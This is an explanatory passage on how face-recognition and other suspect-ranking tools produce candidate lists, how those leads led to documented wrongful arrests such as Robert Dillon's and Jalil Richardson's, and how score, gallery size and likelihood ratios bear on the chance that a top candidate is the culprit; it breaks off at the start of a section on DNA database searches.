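# How AI tools should present ranked suspects to investigators

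## What suspect-ranking tools do and how a result becomes a case

A suspect-ranking tool is software that returns one or more people as possible culprits in a crime. Police use these tools when they have a trace of an unknown person, such as a frame of security video or a fingerprint on a window. The software searches a database of known people, or reads the case file, and suggests whoever fits best. British forces run around 25,000 face searches a month against some 19 million custody photographs, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of an independent accuracy test.

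Police have arrested innocent people whom these tools put forward as suspects. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) reports over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss one wrongly arrested man's suit against a detective. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

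Requiring corroboration is most of the answer, but a search result can produce its own corroboration. When an examiner agrees with the software and a witness picks the same face, the file contains evidence that would not exist if the search had returned somebody else.

### The tools

The recent wrongful arrests involve one-to-many face search, in which software compares one photograph of an unknown person with every face in a database. (Live face recognition, which scans passers-by for people on a watchlist, rests on the same comparison. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, counted 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales using it in March 2026.)

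Automated fingerprint search is much older. An examiner first judges whether a print from the scene holds enough detail to be worth searching. The system then returns a list of potential matches for the examiner to evaluate, as Lab Manager's *Automated Fingerprint Analysis Is One Step Closer to Reality* describes. The lists can be long. NIST, the US standards institute, requests 100 candidates per search when it tests these systems against about 1.6 million enrolled people. Some products also attach a verdict, such as the software in Maine's fingerprint section, which puts a green check mark and the word "IDENT" beside any result that scores above 3500. The state's staff instructions, *Entering and Searching Prints in Case AFIS* (2024), describe that cutoff as "relatively arbitrary" and require the examiner to verify every result, whether or not it is marked. One fingerprint search led FBI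 examiners to wrongly tie Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon lawyer, to the 2004 Madrid train bombings. The Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011) was still following up the error seven years later.

A DNA database search usually starts from cleaner data. A laboratory reduces the sample to a profile, a short list of numbers that show how many times certain sequences repeat at fixed places in the genome, and the software looks for stored profiles with the same numbers. A full profile from one person often produces a single hit or none. Partial or mixed samples can fit several people. Some jurisdictions also deliberately search for near matches, who might be relatives of the culprit, and this produces a list of names to investigate.

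The newest tools are assistants built on large language models. Instead of searching a gallery of faces or prints, they read witness statements, phone records and police reports and answer a detective's questions about them. If a detective asks who had the opportunity to commit the crime, the answer may amount to a ranking of suspects, written in fluent prose with no score.

### A face search from start to finish

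Robert Williams's arrest in Detroit was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face match. The lawsuit that followed made the whole search public, and *Peepers & Pixels* (Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs it from the court papers.

The search began with the probe image, the picture of the unknown person. Investigators had three stills from surveillance video of a theft. The stills were rated "poor" quality, but the search went ahead. Officers elsewhere have edited the probe image before searching. Clare Garvie's *What Defense Counsel Should Know About Facial Recognition Technology* (2023), an article for NACDL, the US association of criminal defense lawyers, lists cases in which officers pasted another person's eyes over the subject's closed ones, so the software was searching for a face that was partly someone else's.

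Next, the software locates the face and passes it through a neural network, which turns it into a list of numbers called a template or embedding. In *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, Bhatta, Dhakal and colleagues (2025) tested networks that turn a face image 112 pixels square into 512 numbers. Training adjusts the network so that two photographs of the same person produce lists that are closer together than those from photographs of different people.

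The software then compares the probe's template with the template of every image in the gallery, the database of known people. Michigan's gallery held about 49 million images, among them current and expired driver's license photos as well as arrest photos. Each comparison yields a similarity score. For two templates *a* and *b*, Bhatta and colleagues used the cosine similarity,

$$s(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|},$$

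which equals 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and sits near 0 when they have little in common. Commercial products have scales of their own. A similarity score measures how alike two images are to one particular algorithm. It is not a probability that they show the same person, and it does not carry over from one product to another. Grother (2026), in *Face Recognition*, a set of slides from NIST, gives results from four commercial algorithms for two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. A 2025 product scored the pair at 0.4118, which on its scale was a strong match. A 2014 product scored the same pair at 0.562, and that was a failed match.

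Someone also has to decide which scores a human will see. One option is to have the software return only faces that score above a threshold. Agencies usually choose the threshold by its false match rate, the share of comparisons between different people that score high enough to count as a match. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers* (Edakoth, Howard and colleagues, 2026) reports that modern systems can stay below one false match per million comparisons while missing under 1% of true pairs. Those figures are for images typical of government uses such as border control, and dim surveillance stills are much harder to match.

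The alternative is to return a fixed number of candidates, whatever their scores. The gallery members that the tool returns as most similar to the probe are called the candidate list. In 2016 GAO, the US Congress's audit office, described an FBI service that let users choose to receive between 2 and 50 candidates. In Detroit two algorithms returned 243 candidates each. An expired license photo of Williams was ninth on one of the lists. His current license photo was also in the gallery but appeared on neither list.

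A tool set to return a fixed number of candidates sorts the gallery by similarity and returns the top of the list, whether or not the culprit is in the gallery. When the culprit is not in the gallery, the search is *culprit-absent*, and everyone on the list is a lookalike, a candidate who resembles the person in the probe but is someone else. Grother puts the algorithm's false alarm rate in that situation at 100%. The list may look the same as one with the culprit at the top. A bigger gallery is more likely to include the culprit, but it also holds more people who could be mistaken for the culprit.

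A threshold helps here because it allows a search to return no candidates. How much it helps depends on where it is set, and Bhatta and colleagues consider a single fixed cutoff unreliable in practice because galleries grow and image quality varies. Users may also be able to change the threshold. Grother's slides include a version of the workflow, labeled with the name of the vendor Clearview AI, in which a search at a threshold of 45 returns no candidates and an optional second search at 42 returns two leads.

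### Some vocabulary, by way of a stolen parcel

A parcel disappears from the hallway of an apartment building. A doorbell camera has a blurry picture of the thief, who wore a red coat. An app compares the picture with photos of the residents and ranks the man in apartment 4 first.

Suppose the thief is known to own a red coat, and one in twenty innocent residents also owns one. Finding a red coat in a resident's closet is then twenty times as probable if that resident is the thief as it is if they are not. A finding's **likelihood ratio** is its probability if the candidate is the culprit divided by its probability if the candidate is not, so the coat's likelihood ratio is twenty. This measures the strength of the coat as evidence, not the chance that a resident who owns one is the thief.

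After every theft, the building manager gives an opinion and says how sure they are as a percentage. If the manager is right in about seven of every ten cases where they say "70 percent sure", those statements are **calibrated**, meaning the stated probabilities match how often the statements are true.

Yesterday the manager could make nothing of the blurry picture. Today, after seeing the app's answer, the manager thinks it plainly shows the man in apartment 4. This is **automation bias**, giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves. If the manager then hears that the man was once convicted of shoplifting, and the two faces start to look even more alike, that is **contextual bias**, in which a fact irrelevant to a judgement changes it. A conviction can be a reason to ask the man some questions, but it isn't evidence that the faces match.

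A neighbor saw the thief leave, so the manager shows the neighbor six photos. One is of the suspect, the man in apartment 4, and the other five are of residents who were abroad that day. Those five are **fillers**, people known to be innocent whose photos are shown with the suspect's. If the neighbor picks a filler, the manager knows the choice is wrong. If the neighbor picks the man in apartment 4, the manager can't tell from the choice alone whether he is the thief or just looks like the thief.

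**Independent evidence**, whose result does not depend on the app's output or on the resemblance behind it, would settle more. An example is a record of the man's key card opening a door across town at the time of the theft. A second neighbor's agreement with the app would not count if it came from looking at the same blurry picture, because it would rely on the same resemblance.

### From candidate list to arrest

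In a police investigation, an examiner is the first to review the candidate list and decide whether anyone on it is the person in the probe image. The Major Cities Chiefs Association calls this review "arguably the most important" step in its guidelines, which Merino and colleagues quote. The examiner in Detroit noted several features that Williams shared with the man in the stills, but also noted that the stills were poor. A face that the examiner selects becomes an "investigative lead".

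Agencies warn investigators not to treat a lead as an identification. Michigan State Police print "This document is not a positive identification" in capitals at the top of their lead reports, and the Home Office treats results from the UK's national database as intelligence that officers must corroborate before they act on it. The detective therefore looks for corroboration, and a witness is often the easiest source to find.

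*What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how police commonly follow up a lead. They put the lead's photograph, or another of the same person, into a lineup with fillers and ask the witness whether the culprit is there. Lineups in the United States usually have six pictures in all. In many of the known wrongful arrests, the witness's choice appears to have been the only evidence for the arrest. Indiana has responded with a law, in effect since 2026, that bars police from holding a lineup for a suspect found through face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

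With a lead and a witness, detectives can form a theory of the case, an account of how and why the suspect did it. Facts that would mean nothing about a stranger, such as an address two miles from the scene or a dark jacket in an old photo, now seem to fit the theory. At this stage, investigators risk tunnel vision, concentrating on one suspect and discounting evidence that points elsewhere.

Investigators then apply to a judge for an arrest warrant. Garvie warns in an NACDL article that these applications often do not mention face recognition explicitly. A judge who reads only that an eyewitness identified the suspect cannot know that software first chose the suspect for looking like the culprit.

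*Manufacturing a case* means the build-up, along this chain, of apparent evidence against an innocent person that traces back to the tool's output. It can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Suppose an innocent man looks like a thief. The algorithm ranks him first because of the resemblance, and the examiner sees the resemblance too. The witness, who honestly remembers the thief's face, picks him for the same reason. The record now contains three findings against him, but all of them rest on his resemblance to the thief and would have been much the same for any other innocent person with that face. An alibi check, by contrast, can clear him however strong the likeness is.

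People who study these cases disagree about how much to blame the technology. Merino and colleagues argue that critics who hold face recognition alone responsible misunderstand its intended role of supporting an ordinary investigation. They point out that police in the known cases frequently skipped ordinary steps such as checking alibis. Garvie replies, in effect, that police mostly do not keep to that role in practice, since the search has often supplied the primary or only evidence of identity. In the case of Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, the detective's only further step was to compare the suspect's photo with Parks's mugshot by eye. Both positions imply that a "lead only" label does little unless somebody goes on to collect evidence that could clear the person identified.

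### Why the tool still has to name people

In an accuracy test that the Home Office commissioned, the national face search system returned the right person in over 99% of searches when that person was in the gallery. Police also use the system to identify missing people and the dead. A tool that never named anyone would keep innocent people off suspect lists, but it would leave a robbery victim who had a clear picture of the robber with no way to find out who it was.

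Wilding and Boffey reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* (December 2025) that British police chiefs had raised the match threshold of their facial recognition system after learning that it wrongly suggested women, Black people and people aged 40 and under more often than others. The change greatly reduced the bias, but it also cut the share of searches that returned any potential match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the month after they made it.

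Those percentages count every search that produced a possible match, right or wrong, so they do not measure how many of the lost results would have led to a culprit rather than a lookalike. Police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people they had questioned because of a false match.

Moving a threshold can only trade one kind of error for the other, because a lower threshold misses fewer culprits but lists more lookalikes. The wording and layout of the result can also reduce the harm. *Non-leading output* is output that does not push the reader towards one candidate more than the evidence supports. It lets a detective receive a weak lead and see that it is weak and that the culprit may not be on the list.

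## Wrongful arrests that began with a face recognition match

The officer investigating Robert Dillon received his name with a single number attached. Dillon, a commercial crabber from Fort Myers, Florida, sued in June 2026 with the help of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU). Most of the details below come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), so they are one side's account, and the claims about what officers did or failed to do are allegations. The ACLU makes several of them "upon information and belief", meaning that the plaintiff believes them but cannot yet prove them.

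### Robert Dillon

Shortly before midnight on November 2, 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. She refused and called her mother, and he left. The next morning an officer watched the security video and photographed the screen with his cell phone. In those photos the man's face is low-resolution, partly in shadow and turned away. The ACLU believes that these photos, not a copy of the video, were used as the probe images. Photographing a screen adds glare and distorts color, so the photos would have given the software less usable detail than the original recording.

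The officer who took over the case interviewed the restaurant's manager. She had been busy that night and had not heard everything the man told the girl, but she called him a "regular customer" whom she had seen several times before. The officer looked through booking photos and the county's sex offender registry, did not find him, and sent the pictures to neighboring agencies.

On December 15 a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that he had run the pictures through a face recognition program. The investigator wrote in his notes, "The photos revealed a 93% match on facial features to Robert Dwayne Dillon." The ACLU believes that the sergeant did not pass on how many candidates the search had returned, what the others scored or how poor the images were, and that he did not caution in his email that the result was only a lead. Someone who reads "93% match" cannot tell that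 93 is a similarity score, or whether five other people scored 92.

The investigator called Dillon that afternoon. As Dillon remembers it, the officer said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon answered that he lived in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away, and had only ever passed the highway exit for Jacksonville Beach. He also described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He then called his local police and the Jacksonville Beach department to ask about the call, and someone at each department told him it sounded like a hoax. The ACLU alleges that the investigator never recorded the conversation in his file.

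In January 2024 another officer showed the manager six photos, first one at a time and then all together. She picked Dillon and wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Nobody showed any photos to the girl. Two days later an analyst searched for Dillon's two vehicles in the records of license plate readers, which are roadside cameras that log passing cars. No reader in the county had recorded either vehicle on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

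The plate search is only modest evidence that Dillon was innocent, because plate readers miss cars and he could have traveled in somebody else's. The distance is much stronger evidence when combined with the manager's statement, because a man who lives 300 miles away is unlikely to be a regular at the McDonald's. The manager also relied on having seen the culprit several times when she chose Dillon from the lineup. If she was right, Dillon must have been in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly, and police could have checked that.

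According to the ACLU, the case file has no entries for the next six months. On July 31, 2024, the investigator applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day. The application quoted the "93% match" and reported that the manager had picked the same man as the software, which made the two look like separate findings. The ACLU alleges that it left out:

- the plate search that found nothing
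- the manager's description of the culprit as a regular, and the distance to Dillon's home
- Dillon's denial and his description of his scar
- the poor quality of the probe images
- the department's own rule that face recognition results are "strictly investigative leads"
- the fact that the manager had been busy with other work during the incident.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on August 26, in front of his wife. He spent the night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on October 24. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* attributes their decision to text messages from Dillon that showed an ordinary day at work.

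The investigator could have looked for evidence of that kind in 2023, and could also have looked for the real culprit. The man in the video collected food without ordering at the counter, so the ACLU infers that he ordered online or through an app, which would have left an account or payment record. It believes police never asked McDonald's for that record. They apparently never looked for video of the regular's earlier visits either, though it might have shown him more clearly.

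### Six other arrests

The details in the table come mainly from the complaint and from Yu and Wessler, two ACLU staff members who have listed the known cases. *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN*, in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026), is the source for the account of Osorio's search, and IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest* is the source for the distance in Lipps's case. For several of these people, the public accounts give only the name the search returned, without the candidate's rank or the length of the list.

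| Person and arrest | What the search returned | What police took as confirmation | What pointed away from this person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Oliver, Detroit, July 2019 | A false match to Oliver | A photo lineup | Full tattoo sleeves, unlike the man in the picture |
| Robert Williams, Detroit, January 2020 | 243 candidates from each of two algorithms, with an expired license photo of Williams ninth on one list | The examiner's choice, then a photo lineup | His current license photo was in the gallery but on neither list |
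| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants, June 2021 | Her name and photo, sent in by someone on an email list | Detectives' own comparison of the photos | She lived in Oklahoma and had social media posts geotagged there |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit, February 2023 | A false match to Woodruff | A photo lineup | She was eight months pregnant, unlike the suspect in the picture |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio, for a Kentucky police department, 2024 | An old booking photo of Osorio and another man's Facebook profile | The detective's own judgement | He lived in Nebraska and was not at the bank |
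| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, on a warrant from Fargo, North Dakota, July 2025 | A false match to Lipps | A visual identification | She was about 1,000 miles away |

The absence of Robert Williams's current license photo from the search results was a reason to doubt the match, since one might expect that photo to score well too if he was the man in the stills. It did not clear him as an alibi would, because people's looks change and photos differ. In Osorio's case, the result itself was a reason for doubt, because the software had returned two different men for one culprit, so at least one of them was wrong. Osorio's suit does not explain why the detective settled on him.

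Police could easily have found most of the facts in the last column. An officer can see tattoos or a pregnancy when meeting the person, and can ask an employer where someone was on a given day. Yu and Wessler give two more examples. New York police arrested Trevis Williams in 2025, although he was eight inches taller and seventy pounds heavier than the suspect. In Nijeer Parks's case, police did not wait for DNA and fingerprint results that would have pointed to someone else.

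A suspect's height, tattoos and whereabouts are evidence independent of the face recognition match. In Kimberlee Williams's case, the only confirmation was a second look at the same two photographs, which is not independent evidence, and she spent six months in jail. In more than half of the 15 cases the ACLU had counted by mid-2026, a witness picked the false match out of a photo lineup. A lineup is a weak check when the false match looks like the culprit, as a later section explains.

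### Jalil Richardson and the police reply

Police have answered some of this criticism, most fully in the case of Jalil Richardson. A man in Jacksonville bought a car and discovered when he tried to register it that it was stolen. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office ran a face search using surveillance footage of the sale, and the software returned Richardson, who lived in Charlotte, North Carolina, with a score of 85%. Police arrested him in March 2026. Prosecutors dropped the case in May, after his lawyer produced timesheets showing he was at work in North Carolina when the car was sold. By then he had spent nearly three months in jail, according to the ACLU, and had lost his job, his home and custody of two of his children.

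The sheriff's office denies that this was an AI misidentification. Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026) prints a statement in which the office calls it "incorrect to assume that facial recognition was the deciding factor". Its officers used the software to find a possible suspect. The buyer then picked Richardson from a photo lineup, and the buyer's brother did the same on a separate occasion. Both had spent about half an hour with the seller. An earlier statement, in Action News Jax's *JSO*, says that Richardson had a full hearing with a lawyer present, where the buyer identified him again and a second judge found probable cause, the level of suspicion the law requires for an arrest.

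This is a better defense than anyone has offered in Dillon's case. Two witnesses had dealt with the culprit face to face. If the sheriff's account is right, officers went and found something besides the match, as a "lead only" policy seems to require. But everything the office lists after the search is either a visual identification of the man the software had selected or a judge's decision that drew on such identifications. The office also mentions "other information" without describing it. A call to Richardson's employer would have been a check that didn't depend on his appearance. Richardson complains that nobody contacted him or tried to find out whether he had been in Florida.

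The same statement describes the similarity score as "a probability rating of how similar the patterns are". That wording could lead a reader to mistake the 85% score for the probability that Richardson was the seller. Reporters asked the office what score it considers high enough to pursue a lead, and in June 2026 it was still working on an answer.

### Why "lead only" warnings failed

Few people defend an arrest based on a match alone. T.K. Waters, the sheriff whose office ran the search in Dillon's case, has said that if someone brought him a face recognition hit as probable cause, he would probably throw them out of his office. After Dillon sued, the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs a face database that agencies across Florida search, said that results are "never 'matches'" and that the Jacksonville Beach officer was wrong to base probable cause solely on a photo the software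 had returned. The Jacksonville Beach police replied that it was up to the State Attorney's Office whether to go forward with a warrant.

Since 2022, Jacksonville Beach's written policy had treated face recognition results only as leads. Osorio's lawsuit against a detective in Florence, Kentucky, describes a similar rule there. The Kentucky League of Cities, an association of local governments, hosts a police policy under which face recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause". Officers in Jacksonville Beach and Florence pursued arrests anyway, and the cases suggest several reasons.

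One problem is that the rules did not define what evidence an officer needs beyond a face recognition match. The Jacksonville Beach order requires action to rest on "the agency's own identity determination" and not solely on the search results. As the ACLU argues, an officer could reasonably think that a photo lineup satisfies this. Richardson's arrest shows that such a rule gives little protection even when officers follow it. A rule that required evidence unrelated to appearance would have led officers to the timesheets. Detroit has moved in this direction under a settlement with Robert Williams, and its officers may no longer request a warrant based only on a face recognition lead and a lineup.

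Warnings also get lost when a search result passes from one person to the next. Kimberlee Williams's case began when a bank investigator sent a picture of a fraudster to an email list of police and private investigators. Someone on the list ran a face search and replied with Williams's name. According to Yu and Wessler, the bank investigator told police in Montgomery County that the identification came from "facial recognition software", without saying who had run the search or how. Police in two other counties learned only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams, a suspect in the Montgomery County investigation. The anonymous search result now looked like another police force's finding, so those two departments had no reason to apply a rule about face recognition.

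Similarly, in Dillon's case, "93% match" went from an email into an officer's notes and then into the warrant application, which omitted the department's rule that results are only leads. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office had faced questions before about how it handled results. According to the ACLU, in 2015 an analyst at the office sent officers the photo and criminal history of Willie Allen Lynch as the likely culprit in a fifty-dollar purchase of crack cocaine, although the algorithm's confidence in the match was low. Detectives later conceded that they had not received the other possible matches. Lynch maintained that the match was false, but the ACLU does not list him among the known wrongful arrests.

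There was also no requirement for anyone to check whether officers had obeyed the warning. The ACLU alleges that no supervisor in Jacksonville Beach reviewed the match, the lineup or the warrant application.

The known arrests show that a warning does not always prevent a wrongful arrest, and in Richardson's case it is hard to see how a more prominent one would have helped. But they do not prove that warnings have no effect. When a detective reads the warning, checks an alibi and drops the lead, there is no arrest or lawsuit, so such cases rarely become public.

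### The ruling in Osorio's suit

A man tried to cash a fraudulent check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. The detective ran a face recognition search with an image from the bank's camera and concluded that the man was Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025, after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith of the federal court for the Eastern District of Kentucky let Osorio's suit for false arrest and malicious prosecution go forward.

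The detective denies wrongdoing. Qualified immunity shields US officials from many lawsuits unless the plaintiff shows a violation of clearly established law. The detective argued that Osorio had not shown one, but the judge denied him immunity at this stage. ID Tech, citing Reuters, reports that the judge also saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued had the detective "painted a full picture" of how he reached his conclusion.

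The ruling came on a motion to dismiss, where a judge asks whether the plaintiff's allegations would amount to a violation if they were true, so it does not settle what the detective did. It also does not clearly apply to the more common kind of case. The judge wrote of an "uncorroborated" conclusion by AI, and lawyers for a police department in Richardson's situation would answer that two eyewitnesses are corroboration. Whether a lineup pick counts as corroboration when the software chose the suspect for his looks is the harder legal question. Osorio's case does not raise it, because the detective apparently relied on the match and his own eyes. The remark about a full picture may apply more easily to other cases, because the ACLU's main complaint about Dillon's warrant is also that the judge in that case saw too little.

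### How many cases there are

In June 2026, when it announced Dillon's suit, the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States (*Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest*, 2026). Its list doesn't include Osorio or Kylese Perryman, on whose behalf the ACLU of Minnesota sued the city of Bloomington over an arrest that it blames on face recognition. In September, Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, described the wrongful arrest of a 38-year-old man, whom she calls "Nick", after another investigation by the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office. These three cases bring the total to at least 18, if the allegations in the lawsuits are right.

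The true number is probably higher, partly because cases can take years to surface. St. Louis police arrested Christopher Gatlin in August 2021, and his case became public in January 2025. Kimberlee Williams's case took almost five years to surface. Some people may never learn that a face search led police to them, since warrant applications often leave it out. Wrongful arrests are also easier to recognize when the person has a strong alibi. Dillon and Richardson could prove that they were at work, but an innocent person who was home alone has no timesheet to show. That person may plead guilty, or may look to others like a guilty person whose case failed.

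Jason Killinger, whom Reno police arrested in 2023 after a casino's face recognition system flagged him, is on the ACLU's list. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes a suit alleging that Reno officers have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on such matches. This remains an allegation, and a person arrested without proper grounds may still be guilty. But if even a small part of it is true, a count of 18 is far too low.

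The count cannot be turned into an error rate without knowing how many arrests followed a face search and how many of the people arrested were innocent. Eighteen wrongful arrests would be 0.09% of 20,000 such arrests, or 0.9% of 2,000. Nobody has published the number of such arrests in the United States, and 18 is only a minimum for the wrongful ones.

Comparing places is difficult for the same reason. Detroit and the Jacksonville area have three known cases each, together a third of the total. Their police may have been unusually careless, but they may also have run more searches or been investigated by more persistent reporters and lawyers.

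The list of arrests also cannot show whether the technology discriminates by race. Most of the people known to have been wrongfully arrested are Black, as Yu and Wessler point out, but the list would also lean that way if police searched for Black suspects more often or if the gallery held more photos of Black people. In tests, many algorithms have produced more false matches for people of color, though Biometric Update notes that the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences. The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office rejects "any assumption that the technology discriminates against any specific skin tones". Dillon is white, so the danger is not confined to one group.

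The benefits are about as poorly measured. Face searches sometimes find the right person. In June 2018, Maryland police used one to identify the man who had just killed five people at the *Capital Gazette* newspaper, whom officers had arrested at the scene without knowing who he was. The conditions were close to ideal, since a good camera angle was available and the suspect was already in custody for reasons unrelated to his face. The British accuracy test described earlier also shows that a good system can produce correct leads. Neither example shows how often searching with a dim surveillance still solves a crime that police would otherwise have left unsolved. To find out, departments would have to record what became of each lead, including those that an alibi ruled out before an arrest.

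## What a high score says about whether the candidate is the culprit

Nobody can count how often the top candidate turns out to be the culprit until police record what becomes of each lead, but a rough estimate is possible. The chance depends on how many people the software searched and how likely the culprit was to be among them, as well as on how strongly the two faces resemble each other.

### Score, rank and probability

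Grother illustrates a fixed-length candidate list with eight scores, which start at 3.142, 2.998 and 1.626 and fall to 0.016. A detective who sees only the ranks cannot tell that the first two candidates are nearly tied or that the eighth hardly resembles the probe. A detective who also sees the scores can tell both, but still not how likely any of the eight is to be the culprit.

If one person committed the crime, the probabilities for everyone in the gallery, plus the probability that it was someone outside it, must add up to 100%. Scores don't have to add up to 100, so six lookalikes can all score 93, but at most one of them could have a 93% chance of being the culprit.

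The right person can also rank first with a low score. In tests of an earlier generation of algorithms, NIST (2019) reported that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first but with a score too low to separate true matches from false ones.

Recent algorithms are very good at putting the right person first. Grother added his own 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and used ten algorithms to search for it with later photos of himself. Several photos, including one in full profile, returned the portrait at rank 1 with a high score. The few failures came from harder photos, and with one of these the portrait missed the top 50. Grother says a face search will always succeed under certain conditions, including a recent algorithm, a good enough photo and a culprit who is in the database. A detective with an unsolved crime can check the algorithm and the photo,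 but cannot check whether the culprit is in the database.

### The size of the gallery

Suppose an agency sets its threshold so that one in a million comparisons between different people counts as a match. That is strict for a passport gate, which compares a traveler with one photo. But a search of a gallery of 10 million people makes 10 million comparisons, so on average it returns ten people who are not the culprit.

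Suppose also that the culprit is in the gallery half the time, and that the software finds them in 90% of those searches. An average search then returns 0.45 correct candidates and 10 wrong ones, so the share of returned candidates who are the culprit is

$$\frac{0.45}{0.45+10}\approx 4\%.$$

With the same algorithm and threshold but a gallery of 100,000, the average search returns only 0.1 wrong candidates, and the share of returned candidates who are the culprit rises to 0.45/0.55, or about 82%. With a gallery the size of Michigan's, about 49 million images, the share would be below 1%.

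The 4% is an average over everyone on the list. The top candidate usually has a better chance, because a culprit who is in the gallery will often outscore the lookalikes. But the top candidate cannot be the culprit in much more than 45% of the searches that return anyone, because the culprit is on the list in only 45% of all searches, and a search of 10 million people at this threshold almost always returns somebody.

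A smaller gallery helps only if it keeps the people who are more likely to have committed the crime, as a gallery of recent local arrestees might for a string of local burglaries. The calculation generously assumed that the small gallery had the same 50% chance of containing the culprit as the large one. If an agency instead deleted 99% of its gallery at random, the chance that the culprit was still in it would fall from 50% to 0.5%, and the share of correct candidates would stay at 4%.

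Experiments show the same effect in the scores themselves. Argueta and colleagues review research in which the scores of lookalikes rose as the gallery grew, while the scores of true matches stayed about the same. What matters most is the number of people in the gallery who belong to the same demographic group as the person in the probe. Doubling the number of men makes searches for men less accurate and hardly affects searches for women. (Their own experiment, which a later section describes, tested whether these better lookalikes also fool witnesses.)

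An agency can compensate by raising the threshold. Edakoth and colleagues note that a search needs a higher threshold than a one-to-one check to give the same protection against false matches. The agency would need a false match rate of one in 100 million to get back to 0.1 wrong candidates per search in a gallery of 10 million. It would then miss more culprits, especially in poor images, and it would need a very large test to confirm that rate.

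### A probability for each candidate

A threshold throws information away, because a candidate who barely clears it counts the same as one who clears it by a wide margin. Likelihood ratios keep that information. Let *f*(*s*) be how often two photos of the same person produce the score *s*, and *g*(*s*) how often photos of two different people do. The likelihood ratio for candidate *i*, whose score is *s*ᵢ, is

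$$LR_i=\frac{f(s_i)}{g(s_i)}.$$

Let *N* be the number of people in the gallery and *q* the probability, before the search, that one of them is the culprit. If each of them is equally likely to be the culprit, each has a starting probability of *q*/*N*, and the starting probability that the culprit is someone else is 1 − *q*. These starting probabilities are called priors.

The search produces *N* scores. If nobody in the gallery is the culprit, every score comes from a comparison between different people, and the probability of the whole set is the product of all the *g*(*s*ⱼ). If candidate *i* is the culprit, one factor changes from *g*(*s*ᵢ) to *f*(*s*ᵢ), which multiplies the product by *LR*ᵢ. Bayes' rule says to multiply each possibility's prior by the probability of the scores under it, then divide by the total. The long product appears in every term and cancels, which leaves

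$$P(\text{candidate } i)=\frac{\frac{q}{N}LR_i}{(1-q)+\frac{q}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}LR_j}$$

and

$$P(\text{nobody in the gallery})=\frac{1-q}{(1-q)+\frac{q}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}LR_j}.$$

For example, suppose a gallery contains one million people and there is an even chance that the culprit is among them (*q* = 0.5). The first candidate has a likelihood ratio of 2 million, the second has 200,000, and everyone else's ratios add up to 300,000. Multiplying these figures by 0.5/1,000,000 gives 1, 0.1 and 0.15. The term for the culprit not being in the gallery is 0.5, which brings the total to 1.75. The first candidate's probability of being the culprit is therefore 1/1.75, or 57%. The table repeats the calculation for two other values of *q*.

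| Who the culprit is | *q* = 10% | *q* = 50% | *q* = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 17% | 57% | 77% |
| Second candidate | 2% | 6% | 8% |
| Anyone else in the gallery | 3% | 9% | 11% |
| Nobody in the gallery | 78% | 29% | 4% |

In this example, the first candidate has a 43% chance of being innocent despite a likelihood ratio of 2 million, because he started as one of a million people, with a prior of one in two million. In a calibrated system, the likelihood ratios of innocent people average exactly 1, since averaging *f*/*g* over scores that occur with frequency *g* adds up *f*, which totals 1. A gallery of a million innocent people therefore contributes about a million to the sum on average, nearly all of it from a few close lookalikes. A candidate needs a ratio well above the size of the gallery to stand out from them.

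The "nobody" row is easy to leave out. If a tool divided 100% between the two candidates on the screen in proportion to their likelihood ratios, the first would get 91%. The arithmetic would be correct, but the result would rest on the assumption that one of the two is guilty.

The formula makes assumptions that real searches can break. It assumes a single culprit and one entry per person, so an agency with several photos of each person would have to combine them first. It also assumes that the scores of different people are unrelated once we know who the culprit is, and that innocent people in the gallery resemble the culprit only by chance. Relatives break the last assumption. Grother names twins and siblings as a cause of high scores between different people, and a culprit's brother may be in the gallery when the culprit is not. The formula also uses only the faces as evidence. Investigators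 can add other evidence by multiplying a candidate's likelihood ratio by the ratio for the new finding, provided the finding does not depend on the resemblance. An alibi that is a hundred times as probable for an innocent man as for the culprit would cut the first candidate's probability of being the culprit from 57% to about 1%.

### The dispute over DNA databases

Statisticians argued over the same problem in the 1990s, when police began to find suspects by searching DNA databases. Suppose a crime-scene profile would match one unrelated person in 10 million, and a search of a million profiles finds one match. They disagreed about how strong the evidence is against the man who matched.

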